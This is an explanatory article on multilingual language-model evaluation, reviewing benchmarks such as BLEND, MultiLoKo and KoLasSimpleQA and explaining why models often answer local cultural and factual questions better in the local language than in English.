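# Why language models can answer local questions better in the local language than in English

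## What does it mean for an answer to be better in a local language?

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn to produce text from an enormous collection of existing writing, much of it in English. They usually score best when researchers test them in English, but many models get more questions about one country's everyday life, history or customs right in that country's own language. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) named this pattern "cultural-linguistic synergy".

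One of their examples is the question "At what age do kids start preschool in China?", which they also give in Chinese (在中国，孩子们几岁开始上幼儿园？). The answer is three. Article 2 of China's Preschool Education Law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国学前教育法*, 2024) defines preschool education as running from age three until primary school. A bilingual person who knew this would give the same answer in either language, but a language model may not.

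If the two answers differ, the English one seems more likely to be better. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, compared with 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German. Websites are only a rough guide to training text, since most developers don't disclose what theirs contains, but a model that has processed more English will normally handle English better.

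Models also tend to score higher on tests in English. In an appendix, Ying and colleagues report giving three small models the same grade-school mathematics problems in several languages. Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 77.1% in English, 66.7% in Spanish and 60.2% in Chinese. Even Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better in English (84.3%) than in Chinese (80.3%), and its English lead grew to more than ten points on MMMLU, a translated exam that covers many academic subjects. Those models are old, but in *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested roughly 80 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On questions with no cultural content, scores were still higher in English than in any of the 13 languages they compared it with.

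Arithmetic is the same in Chinese as in English, so most of Llama's 17-point drop presumably comes from its weaker Chinese. How well a model understands and writes a language, whatever the topic, is usually called language proficiency.

But tests translated from English stay centred on the English-speaking world, however many languages they cover. A mathematics score in Chinese, for example, doesn't measure what a model knows about Chinese kindergartens. To correct this bias, *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) uses questions written from scratch in 31 languages.

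### Local and culture-neutral questions

A local question is one that requires knowledge of a particular country, region or community. A culture-neutral question, such as what the square root of 81 is or what charge an electron has, has the same answer everywhere.

The line between local and non-local questions is not sharp, and a borderline question could easily count as local in one study and not in another. Hupkes and Bogoychev had annotators rate Wikipedia passages from 1, for topics specific to a language (such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden), to 5, for things known worldwide, such as YouTube. They removed everything rated above 3, which still left some fairly well-known topics. *Global MMLU* (2025), a 42-language version of a widely used English exam, used human annotators to label questions as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic, and the ranking of models changes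 when only the sensitive questions are scored. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of whether models favour documents in the language of the question, used another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort the questions.

The preschool question comes from *BLEND*, a set of everyday questions by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024). They asked native speakers from 16 countries and regions to propose questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and working life, then turned these into 500 templates that fit any country, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat there. They asked people because websites like Wikipedia seldom record such habits. MultiLoKo's questions, by contrast, come from popular Wikipedia pages, so somebody has certainly written the answers down.

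### The two-by-two design

Most of the evidence rests on a grid with the language of the question on one axis and its cultural content on the other. Ying and colleagues took the BLEND questions for the United States and for China and asked both sets in both languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored as follows, with 500 questions behind each figure:

| | Questions about the US | Questions about China |
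|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Down the right-hand column the questions stay the same and only the language changes. The difference is the in-language advantage: accuracy in the local language minus accuracy in English on the same questions. Writing a(culture, language) for a model's accuracy in one cell,

in-language advantage for China = a(China, Chinese) − a(China, English) = 76 − 70 = +6 points.

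When English does better, the figure is negative.

Along each row of the grid, the language stays the same and the culture changes. Claude scored 13 points lower on questions about China than on questions about the United States when asked in English, and 6 points lower when asked in Chinese. Those gaps reflect how much more the model knows about American life, or perhaps how much easier the American questions are. They don't show which language is better for a question about China. Using Chinese raised Claude's score on those questions by 6 points, even though it still did better on the American ones.

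Comparing cells diagonally is worse because the language and the country both change at once. Myung and colleagues found that models averaged 79.22% on questions about the United States in English and 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. That is a fair measure of how poorly those models worked for an Ethiopian user writing in Amharic. But we can't tell from the two numbers how much of the gap comes from weak Amharic and how much from limited knowledge of Ethiopia.

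Measuring the in-language advantage therefore requires translating the same questions into two or more languages. Native speakers did this for BLEND. Ying and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate the American questions into other languages, and four computational linguists then checked a sample of 100. Hupkes and Bogoychev commissioned human translations in both directions, plus machine translations for comparison. A clumsy translation can by itself lower a score in any language, and this drop is the translation loss. It is a particular worry when the English questions are translated from local-language originals, as in *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set in particular cultures. There, models scored 36.40% on the English translations, about eight points less than on the originals.

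Studies also differ in what they compare local questions with, and their results are not interchangeable. The grid above compares questions about two countries, and a question about American preschools is itself a local question whose local language is English. Zhang and colleagues instead compared local questions with culture-neutral ones, which should not favor any language, so the gap between languages on the neutral questions can serve as an estimate of proficiency. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared questions written for each of 30 non-English languages with questions written for English speakers. They call the in-language advantage the "mother tongue effect".

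### Transfer and resource level

A model would have no in-language advantage, apart from noise, if it had an equal command of Chinese and English and could use in English everything it had learned from Chinese text. Using knowledge in one language that was learned from text in another is called cross-lingual transfer. For example, a model that learns the kindergarten age from Chinese websites and gives it correctly in English has transferred that knowledge. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that models have a very limited ability to do this, especially open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

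A poor command of Chinese lowers a model's Chinese score, while a failure to carry knowledge learned in Chinese into English lowers its English score. These problems push the measured gap in opposite directions, so a model with both could show no gap.

How serious each problem is depends partly on a language's resource level, meaning how much digital text and how many datasets exist in it. Zhang and colleagues sort their 13 languages into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are Telugu and Nepali; Bengali and Greek; Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch; and Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict a language's level, since Bengali has many times more speakers than Dutch but is one level lower.

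### How a test decides that an answer is right

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a few options. Scoring is simple, but blind guessing among four options gets 25% right on average. Zhang and colleagues, who use this format in both languages, kept only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions. BLEND also has multiple-choice questions, with answers from other countries as the wrong options. Myung and colleagues released these only in English, so they can be used to compare how well a model knows different countries, but not to test for an in-language advantage.

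In short-answer tests, the model writes a few words of its own. For BLEND, normally five people from each country answered every question, and a model's reply counts as correct if it matches any of their answers. Software first strips word endings and accents so that a plural or a missing accent does not count as an error. Questions that three or more of the people could not answer are left out of the scoring. On average, about three of the five agreed on the most common answer, so many questions have several acceptable answers.

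Even preschool age varies more than the law suggests. Public kindergartens in Beijing generally take children from three to six, but the Beijing Municipal Government's *Are public kindergartens in Beijing free of charge or fee-based?* (2026) adds that the city encourages suitably equipped ones to open classes for two-year-olds. The answer "two" is therefore not clearly wrong, but under BLEND's rule a model that gives it earns the point only if an annotator mentioned that age. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that, even with their software, some correct answers are still counted as errors because of differences in wording.

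Exact match is stricter. Hupkes and Bogoychev convert a reply to lower case, remove its punctuation, and accept it only if the result is identical to an answer on a reference list. The list can include variants, such as "four" and "4", but a reply like "usually around three" would fail if the list held only "3" and "three", even though the model plainly knew the age. If a model tends to be wordier in one language than in another, these misses will widen or narrow the gap between the two scores even if the model knows the same amount in both.

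### Facts, values and quality

In all of these studies, "better" means more often correct. Researchers separately study whether a model's opinions agree with those of a population, often under the name cultural alignment. For example, a researcher can look up the age at which Chinese children start preschool. But if the question is whether it is good for a three-year-old to spend the day away from home, the researcher can only compare the model's view with the views of people in China.

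Knowing more about a place and expressing its people's attitudes need not go together. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm et al., 2025) found no consistent relationship between how well models handle a language and how closely they align with its speakers' culture. The link was positive for Google's Gemma models but inconsistent for OpenAI's models and the OLMo family. So a finding that models express more Chinese attitudes when people write to them in Chinese would not establish that they know more about China in Chinese. BLEND is a borderline case because it asks about facts of behaviour, such as what people eat on their birthdays, but its right answers rest only on what a handful of local people reported.

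Accuracy on short questions also differs from the quality of longer replies. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote open-ended questions modelled on real chatbot conversations and found that models consistently gave poorer answers in low-resource languages. A model could answer questions about local facts better in the local language than in English and still give worse answers in that language for most other purposes.

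### Competing explanations

A model might get a fact right in Chinese but wrong in English for several reasons. One explanation is that training text about a place is mainly in the local language, and models carry little of that knowledge into English. *Where's Waldo?* notes that local Wikipedias often cover regional topics that the English edition lacks. Another is that the language of the question acts as a cue to the culture it concerns, which would fit Jain and Chopra's finding that changing the language changes the cultural context a model draws on. A third is that the model stores the fact but retrieves it more easily in one language than in another. Ying and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activity of the model's artificial neurons. Finally, the tests themselves may produce some of the gap, through translation loss or scoring rules that treat two languages unequally.

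## What did the study that named the effect find?

Ying and colleagues took their questions from BLEND. Myung and colleagues, who introduced BLEND in 2024, had already reported a version of the same result. They found that models did better in the local language on questions about well-represented cultures, such as those of Spain and China, but better in English on questions about under-represented ones, such as Ethiopia's.

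### How local people wrote BLEND

At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of BLEND's six categories. They were told to avoid stereotypes, yes-or-no questions and, as far as possible, plain factual questions. Myung and colleagues then removed duplicates and questions that applied to only one country. As a result, the same 500 templates work everywhere, but BLEND leaves out some of the most local knowledge. For example, it can include a question about which holiday Chinese families get together on (four people named the Spring Festival and four the Mid-Autumn Festival), but not one about what they eat at either holiday.

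The people who answered the questions came from the country or region they were asked about and had normally spent more than half their lives there. North Korea was the exception, since three of its five participants had not. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, for half of the 16 countries and regions, and directly recruited five people for each of the others. Each person could give up to three short answers to a question, without using a search engine or a chatbot.

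Respondents from the same country nearly agreed on some questions but not on others. When asked about popular street food, all five Azerbaijanis said doner kebab and four South Koreans said tteokbokki (stir-fried rice cakes), but the Chinese answers included roasted sausage, barbecue and candied haw.

One or two reviewers per country then removed answers that rested on a misunderstanding, grouped different wordings of the same answer and translated everything into English to make the English answer list. A model that answers "tanghulu" in English gets no credit if the reviewers listed only "candied haw", even though both names refer to the same snack. This could lower English scores and make the in-language advantage look larger than it is.

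The scoring rule is otherwise fairly generous, since a reply only has to contain one of the accepted answers. A model that lists five dishes gets the point if any of them is accepted. Myung and colleagues asked every question with two prompts and averaged the scores. One prompt just asked for an answer, and the other told the model that it was a person from the country explaining the country's culture to a foreigner.

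### BLEND's results by country

BLEND covers 13 languages, and SemEval-2026 Task 7, a research competition, has since extended it. The table shows results for three of the 17 models that Myung and colleagues tested on the short-answer questions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It omits the United States and the United Kingdom, where the local language is English. The last three columns give the in-language advantage in percentage points.

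| Place (language) | GPT-4, local language | GPT-4, English | GPT-4 advantage | Claude 3 Opus advantage | GPT-3.5 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 79.00 | 67.91 | +11.1 | +17.5 | +12.4 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 77.45 | 63.15 | +14.3 | +17.2 | +10.4 |
| China (Chinese) | 77.32 | 70.89 | +6.4 | +9.9 | +4.1 |
| Algeria (Arabic) | 67.62 | 64.76 | +2.9 | +7.9 | +1.0 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 80.95 | 69.68 | +11.3 | +14.5 | +5.2 |
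| North Korea (Korean) | 49.32 | 46.62 | +2.7 | +13.4 | −4.4 |
| Iran (Persian) | 73.03 | 65.46 | +7.6 | +16.6 | −0.9 |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 77.50 | 70.00 | +7.5 | +15.2 | +9.9 |
| Greece (Greek) | 70.43 | 68.70 | +1.7 | +8.2 | −4.7 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 45.93 | 37.69 | +8.2 | +11.4 | −19.1 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 25.85 | 45.97 | −20.1 | −5.4 | −36.3 |
| Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani) | 62.05 | 64.61 | −2.6 | +9.0 | −15.2 |
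| West Java (Sundanese) | 55.79 | 55.68 | +0.1 | +5.8 | −17.3 |
| Assam (Assamese) | 49.06 | 54.09 | −5.0 | +3.7 | −41.5 |

GPT-3.5's results closely match the main finding. It scored higher in the local language for six places, all with medium- or high-resource languages. It scored higher in English by less than five points for Iran, Greece and North Korea, and by 15 points or more for the other five places. In Assamese it scored 6.92%, compared with 48.43% in English.

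Among the stronger models, GPT-4 did better in the local language in 11 of the 14 places and Claude 3 Opus in 13, including several whose languages have very little digital text. Amharic is the only language in which all three did clearly worse than in English. The finding that English is better for under-represented cultures therefore holds on average, but that average includes many models that score very low in those cultures' languages.

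The figures for Claude 3 Opus warrant some caution, however, because it scored about the same in English as GPT-3.5, which is surprising for a much stronger model. Either its knowledge in English really was little better, or its English answers often differed in wording from the translated list.

Even on questions about China, six of the 17 models scored higher in English than in Chinese, four of them by less than a point. Alibaba's three Qwen1.5 models and Claude 3 Opus had the largest advantages in Chinese, roughly 10 to 12 points.

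Myung and colleagues also had people examine a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers. For West Java, the model often answered food questions with "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, whatever the question was. It sometimes replied to Azerbaijani questions in Turkish. For North Korea, it tended to answer from a South Korean point of view, and 18.33% of the examined replies used words found only in the South. GPT-4's scores for the two Koreas differ by more than 30 points even though both use Korean, so a result for one country may not hold for another with the same language.

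### How Ying and colleagues extended it

Ying and colleagues, who presented their paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, define the in-language advantage for a culture as a model's accuracy on questions about that culture asked in its own language, minus its accuracy on questions about that culture asked in English. For China, this is the accuracy on questions about China asked in Chinese minus the accuracy on those asked in English.

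They used seven languages, each paired with one place: English with the United States, Chinese with China, Spanish with Spain, Indonesian with Indonesia, Korean with South Korea, Persian with Iran, and Sundanese with West Java. They asked about each place in its own language. To save time and money, the only other combinations they tested were questions about the other six places in English and questions about the United States in the other six languages. Nobody asked a model about Korea in Spanish. This leaves 19 sets of 500 questions, or 9,500 in all:

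- questions about all seven places, in English (3,500)
- questions about the six places outside the United States, each in its own language (3,000)
- questions about the United States in each of the six other languages (3,000)

BLEND already contained all the questions except the last group, which GPT-4o translated. For each question, Ying and colleagues gave GPT-4o the matching local question in both languages so that the translation would follow the same format.

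The four linguists who checked 100 of these translations scored each one from 1 to 3. A 1 meant the content was wrong or badly expressed, a 2 meant it was accurate but in a different format, and a 3 meant the content and format were both right. On average, 97.8% received a 3 and none received a 1. A hundred is a small sample of 3,000 translations into six languages. But translation errors would not affect the in-language advantages for China, Indonesia or Iran, because both sides of those comparisons use BLEND's own questions.

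The eight models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cohere's Command R, Google's Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Bloomz-7B, a multilingual model from 2022. The number before "B" is the approximate parameter count in billions, so four of the eight are fairly small.

### The in-language advantage

Averaged over the eight models, the in-language advantage was +8.8 points for questions about China and +15.7 points for questions about Indonesia. For Iran it was −0.95 points, so English was slightly better.

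BLEND also found a local-language advantage for China and Indonesia, but it was about half as large. Averaging all 17 models in BLEND's published tables gives an advantage of about 3.8 points for China and 8.0 for Indonesia. Both studies used the same local-language and English questions, but the models were mostly different, and Ying and colleagues used only a plain instruction for these results, without averaging in a persona prompt. The sizes are therefore best read as results for particular models and prompts, not as stable properties of Chinese or Indonesian.

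Ying and colleagues attribute the Persian result to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian in its training data. The average covers only eight models, so a single model that scored 40 points lower in Persian than in English would lower it by five points.

Of the smaller models the study examined more closely, Llama-3-8B did better in Persian and Qwen2.5-7B did better in English. Neither showed an advantage in Sundanese. The study's project page, *Dual Evaluation* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless lists Iran alongside China and Indonesia as a place where the local language gives better results. The average in the paper doesn't support this, although it may be true of the stronger models, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both did clearly better in Persian in the BLEND tests.

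Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered questions about the United States best in English. Ying and colleagues count this as the same effect, but it is weaker evidence because language models usually handle English best. The score would likely be higher in English even if matching the language to the culture made no difference.

### Why American questions still come out ahead

Models generally did best on questions about the United States, whichever language they were asked in. When the questions were in English, scores fell from American culture to Spanish and again to Sundanese. The same was mostly true when both sets were in Spanish:

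| Model, asked in Spanish | Questions about the US | Questions about Spain | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.5 | 58.9 | +15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 62.0 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6 | 72.0 | +7.6 |
| Command R | 73.4 | 69.9 | +3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7 | 70.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 76.5 | +1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 81.0 | +1.0 |
| Bloomz-7B | 52.8 | 53.6 | −0.8 |

Seven of the eight models scored higher on the American questions, even though only those were machine-translated. Llama-3-8B had the largest gap, at 15.6 points. The gaps for the two strongest models were about one point, which is too small to mean much because a score near 75% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way.

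Some of the gap could also come from BLEND's answer lists. Questions about the United States have an average of 4.38 listed answers and questions about Spain have 3.89, so a model has slightly more ways to be right about the United States. This affects comparisons between countries much more than it affects the in-language advantage, because each question has the same listed answers in both languages, apart from translation.

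It may seem odd that models know American life best even in Spanish, yet answer questions about other countries better in those countries' languages. But one result compares countries and the other compares languages, and both can hold at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's four scores for China and the United States give an idea of how large each effect is. Suppose its accuracy is the sum of what it knows about the country, how well it does in the language, and a bonus m when the two match. Then

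2m = a(US, English) + a(China, Chinese) − a(US, Chinese) − a(China, English) = 83 + 76 − 82 − 70 = 7,

so a match is worth about 3.5 points. The same four numbers give the benefit of being asked about the United States instead of China:

(83 + 82 − 70 − 76) / 2 = 9.5 points.

The country a question is about affects the score more than whether the question is in that country's language, so scores on the American questions are higher in both languages. Matching the language still helps, and accounts for about 3.5 points of Claude's six-point gain on questions about China when they are asked in Chinese. The other 2.5 points come from Claude doing slightly better in Chinese overall, which may be noise. This rough calculation assumes that matching helps as much for English and America as for Chinese and China, but it shows that matching can help even though the American questions score higher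 in both languages.

Ying and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains more text about English-speaking life in every language it covers. The researchers could not check this because developers had not fully released the data.

### How far the results reach

The averages cover eight models from 2022 to 2024 and give Bloomz-7B as much weight as GPT-4o. Newer models may behave differently, and the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in BLEND suggests the differences could be large for languages with little digital text.

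The study also tests each language with just one place, a limitation that Ying and colleagues acknowledge and plan to address by adding others. A positive result for Spanish in Spain doesn't establish one for Bolivia, and BLEND's results for the two Koreas show how much countries that share a language can differ.

A less obvious problem lies in the instructions that came before each question. Ying and colleagues published three in every language. In English, Instruction 1 asks for a single answer without explanations. Instruction 2 asks for one word or an unbroken phrase, and Instruction 3 for the answer the model thinks most appropriate. But some of the versions in other languages are not equivalent:

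| Instruction | How it differs | Results it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Korean 2 | Tells the model that it is a South Korean explaining the country's culture to a foreigner, and doesn't ask for one word or phrase | The analysis of neuron activity for Korean, and Korean scores averaged over all three instructions |
| Sundanese 1 | Is in Indonesian, word for word the same as Indonesian 1 | Sundanese scores averaged over all three instructions |
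| Indonesian 3 | Is in English, and adds a request for one word | Indonesian scores averaged over all three instructions |

The averaged scores appear in the paper's appendix. The main accuracy results, including the advantages for China, Indonesia and Iran and the comparison in Spanish, use only Instruction 1. Its Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Spanish versions all describe essentially the same task as the English one, so these mismatches can't explain the gains of 8.8 and 15.7 points.

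The Korean persona is the most serious of the three. It closely resembles BLEND's second prompt, so it may be there by mistake. Because the English version of Instruction 2 has no persona, the neuron results for Korean mix the effect of changing the language with the effect of telling the model it is South Korean.

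## Does the effect hold for facts drawn from local sources?

Unlike BLEND's questions about everyday customs, many local questions, such as who founded a Thai political party or where a monastery in Montenegro stands, have a single documented answer. Three studies from 2025 tested whether models also answer these better in the local language. Their models all came out by early 2025 and are several generations behind the best ones of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues later ran a wider test that included newer models.

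### Questions from much-visited Wikipedia pages

Hupkes and Bogoychev built MultiLoKo from the 6,000 Wikipedia pages most visited between 2016 and 2021 in each of 31 languages. They took passages at random and kept only those that annotators rated as locally relevant.

Native speakers then wrote 500 questions in each language. Each question needed one short answer that would not change over time, and answering it had to take more than copying a sentence from the passage. Two other people answered each question using the passage, and Hupkes and Bogoychev discarded the question if either answer disagreed with the original. Human translators put the remaining questions into English. The main results cover 250 questions per language, from the more popular pages, and the other 250 serve as a hidden test.

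The table gives each model's mother tongue effect, its in-language advantage under exact match, averaged over the 30 non-English languages. The margins are two standard errors. A base model continues text, so the researchers first showed it five worked examples. A chat model has been further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Average accuracy, 31 languages (%) | Mother tongue effect (points) |
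|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (chat) | 34.4 | +6.1 ± 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 34.3 | +6.4 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 34.0 | +3.1 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (chat) | 27.7 | +4.0 ± 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 26.9 | +2.7 ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 21.7 | +0.5 ± 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 21.6 | −2.2 ± 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (base) | 19.7 | +2.5 ± 2.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (chat) | 10.1 | −5.4 ± 2.0 |
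| Qwen2.5 72B (chat) | 2.5 | −1.5 ± 1.0 |

The table leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose English replies the scoring software could not read.

The five most accurate models all did better in the local language than in English, by more than the margin of error. A gain of six points is smaller than the 15.7 that Ying and colleagues found for Indonesia, but these questions are much harder, and Gemini got roughly a fifth more of them right in the local language. At the bottom of the table, the chat version of Qwen2.5 gave too few acceptable answers in any language for its figure to mean much, and Mixtral's −2.2 is compatible with no effect.

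The effect also varied widely between languages, from −10 to +16 points for Gemini, −9 to +13 for GPT-4o, and −7 to +12 for Llama 3.1 405B. Some of that variation is noise, since with 250 questions chance alone can move the figure for one language by around six points.

Models scored very poorly in nearly all the languages that English matched or beat. The exception was Hindi, in which they did reasonably well, though they did better still in English. When Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages from easiest to hardest, translating the questions into English moved Hindi's set from 14th place to fifth and Bengali's from 26th to fourth, but Russian's from seventh to 21st. The Hindi and Bengali questions were therefore not especially hard, and the larger problem was probably the models' command of those languages.

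There is no sign that the effect is larger for more obscure topics. The hidden test's questions come from less popular pages, and average accuracy fell from 24% to 21%, but the average mother tongue effect was 1.6 points in both halves.

The size of the effect doesn't show how well a model transfers knowledge between languages. The effect could be small because the model transfers knowledge well, or because its English training text happened to cover Swedish singers and Bengali radio stations. Hupkes and Bogoychev make this point themselves. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, also notes that MultiLoKo describes the gaps without separating their causes.

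### Right in one language, wrong in the other

A model could score 30% in both languages and still get different questions right in each. To check for this, Hupkes and Bogoychev took the questions a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages and calculated what share it answered correctly in both. They call this share consistency.

Suppose a model answers 100 local questions in both languages, with these results:

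| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 19 |
| Right only in the local language | 14 |
| Right only in English | 8 |
| Wrong in both | 59 |

The model answered 33% of the questions correctly in the local language and 27% in English, so the mother tongue effect is +6 points. It answered 41 questions correctly in at least one language, but only 19 of those (about 46%) in both.

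The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 46% consistency, which is the actual figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and the highest of any model in the study. GPT-4o reached 45% and the chat version of Mixtral only 21%. The model in the example answered 22 questions correctly in only one of the two languages, although its two scores are six points apart. It got eight of those right only in English, so even a model with a clear in-language advantage can lose some correct answers when it switches to the local language.

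Exact matching probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Chat models sometimes wrote "Francisco Franco was born in 1936" when the test called for only the year, and they did this more often in some languages than in others. But base models mostly kept to the requested format, and the base version of the larger Llama was no more consistent than Gemini.

### Widely known facts and local ones

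*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether translation into English affects local facts differently from widely known ones. Its benchmark, KoLasSimpleQA, covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese.

The researchers separated local from general facts by counting links between language editions of Wikipedia. Local questions, such as which Cantonese opera singer Wu Qianfeng trained under, came from articles with no counterpart in any other language. General questions, such as what the capital of Lombardy is, came from the articles with the most counterparts. The general facts are very widely documented, but they can still belong to a particular culture. Lombardy's capital is a fact about Italy, so when the question is asked in Chinese, neither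 Chinese nor English is the local language.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, translated them into English, and filtered out bad ones. Two native speakers then checked the rest. This left 1,306 general questions and 841 local ones. Russian had the fewest local questions, with 57.

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini from OpenAI, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, three versions of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. GPT-4o graded the replies, so a correct answer didn't need to match the reference word for word. The score combines the percentage of all questions that a model answered correctly with the percentage it got right among those it attempted. For example, GPT-4o got 21% of the local Chinese questions right, or 28% of those it attempted, for a score of 24. The table shows the two models with the highest scores on general questions,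 asked in the original language.

| Language | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, local | DeepSeek-R1, general | DeepSeek-R1, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90 | 39 | 91 | 25 |
| Chinese | 95 | 24 | 97 | 52 |
| Czech | 92 | 38 | 92 | 31 |
| Hungarian | 88 | 28 | 88 | 17 |
| Korean | 87 | 38 | 87 | 25 |
| Russian | 86 | 24 | 92 | 14 |
| Serbian | 94 | 42 | 94 | 24 |
| Thai | 86 | 31 | 88 | 20 |
| Vietnamese | 94 | 55 | 93 | 52 |

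GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 score almost the same on general questions, and both do far worse on local ones. GPT-4o scored highest of all 12 models on local questions in every language except Chinese, where R1 scored more than twice as high. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so R1 may have learned from more Chinese text than GPT-4o.

Jiang and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate each question into English before passing it to the model. Translation improved most models' scores on general questions in most languages, but on local questions models generally did better in the original language. The paper shows these differences in a chart without giving exact figures.

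The two sets gave opposite results even though the models and the translator were the same. If translation into English always did damage, it would have lowered the general scores too, and if models were simply better in English, translation would have raised the local scores. The comparison is imperfect, though, because translation probably loses more in the local questions. Milan has a standard English name, but a minor opera singer or a Vietnamese commune may not, and a model that has read about the singer in Chinese might not recognise the name in Latin letters.

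The researchers' choice of local questions also favours the original language, because none of the source articles had an English counterpart. But a lack of English sources doesn't guarantee that models will do better in the original language. *MSQA* (2026) used another set of questions written separately in each language and found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, yet translating the questions into English brought modest gains.

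The models' confidence ratings were also a poor guide to their accuracy on local questions. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with each answer, the ratings for local questions differed from the models' actual accuracy by about 50 points on average in the original language and 48 in English. For general questions, the gaps were 13 and 6 points. A user therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to tell which language gave the better local answer.

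### Exam questions in Chinese, Korean and Arabic

Kang and Kim (2025), in *When Language Shapes Thought*, used multiple-choice questions from existing tests: 1,060 from the Chinese test CMMLU and the multilingual SeaEval, 1,345 from the Korean test CLIcK, and 1,466 from ArabicMMLU. They kept topics such as history, law, food and, for Arabic, Islamic studies, and removed questions about grammar and vocabulary because translation could change their meaning. They translated the questions into English with Google's translation service. The results below are from the paper's first version, titled *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*.

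The table gives the in-language advantage in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Chinese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | +10.4 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.9 | +7.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.8 | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.0 | +3.3 | −4.9 |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did better in the original language throughout. Llama and Mistral did so in Chinese and Korean but not in Arabic, which neither developer listed among the languages covered by its model's instruction training. The older GPT-3.5 scored 17 points lower in Arabic than in English. GPT-4o-mini scored five points higher in Arabic on the same questions, so Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 probably did no better in Arabic because their Arabic is weak. The subject may also play a part, because a lot has been written about Islam in English.

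Llama 3 70B, an older model, replied in English to more than 99% of the Korean questions, yet it scored 64.2% on them, compared with 61.8% on the English versions. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model can benefit from reading a question in the local language even if it answers in English.

### How the three tests compare

| | Hupkes and Bogoychev | Jiang and colleagues | Kang and Kim |
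|---|---|---|---|
| Source of local questions | Much-visited Wikipedia pages | Wikipedia articles found in only one language | Existing tests |
| Local languages | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| English version | Human translators | GPT-4o | Google's translation service |
| Scoring | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | Choice of option |

All three put each local question to models in two languages, and in all three the stronger models generally did better in the local language. The scoring methods differ so much that no single scoring rule is likely to explain the result. For example, exact matching can penalise wordy answers, but wordiness matters much less when the model only has to choose A, B, C or D.

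Translation loss can also inflate the in-language advantage in these tests, because only their English questions are translations. MultiLoKo's human translations should reduce this problem, since its machine translations gave lower scores on average. Its effects are smaller than most of the positive effects Kang and Kim found, but better translation may not be the reason, because the models, questions and formats also differ.

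None of the three tests separates countries that share a language the way BLEND does. Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge that their Spanish, French and Chinese questions probably mix several cultures. Arabic questions in the other two tests could likewise be about any of several countries.

### Telling a model which language to think in

Kang and Kim also tried to get the benefit of the local language without translating the question. They put an instruction such as "Think in Chinese and answer in English" before the English question, a method they call Language-to-Thought prompting.

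Telling the models to think in the local language about a question in English raised the score for all 12 combinations of model and language, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. On the Chinese and Korean questions, where models had scored an average of 6.3 points higher in the original language than in English, the instruction recovered about 1.4 points. The opposite instruction, to think in English about a question in the local language, lowered the score in all 12 cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all 24 fit the same pattern.

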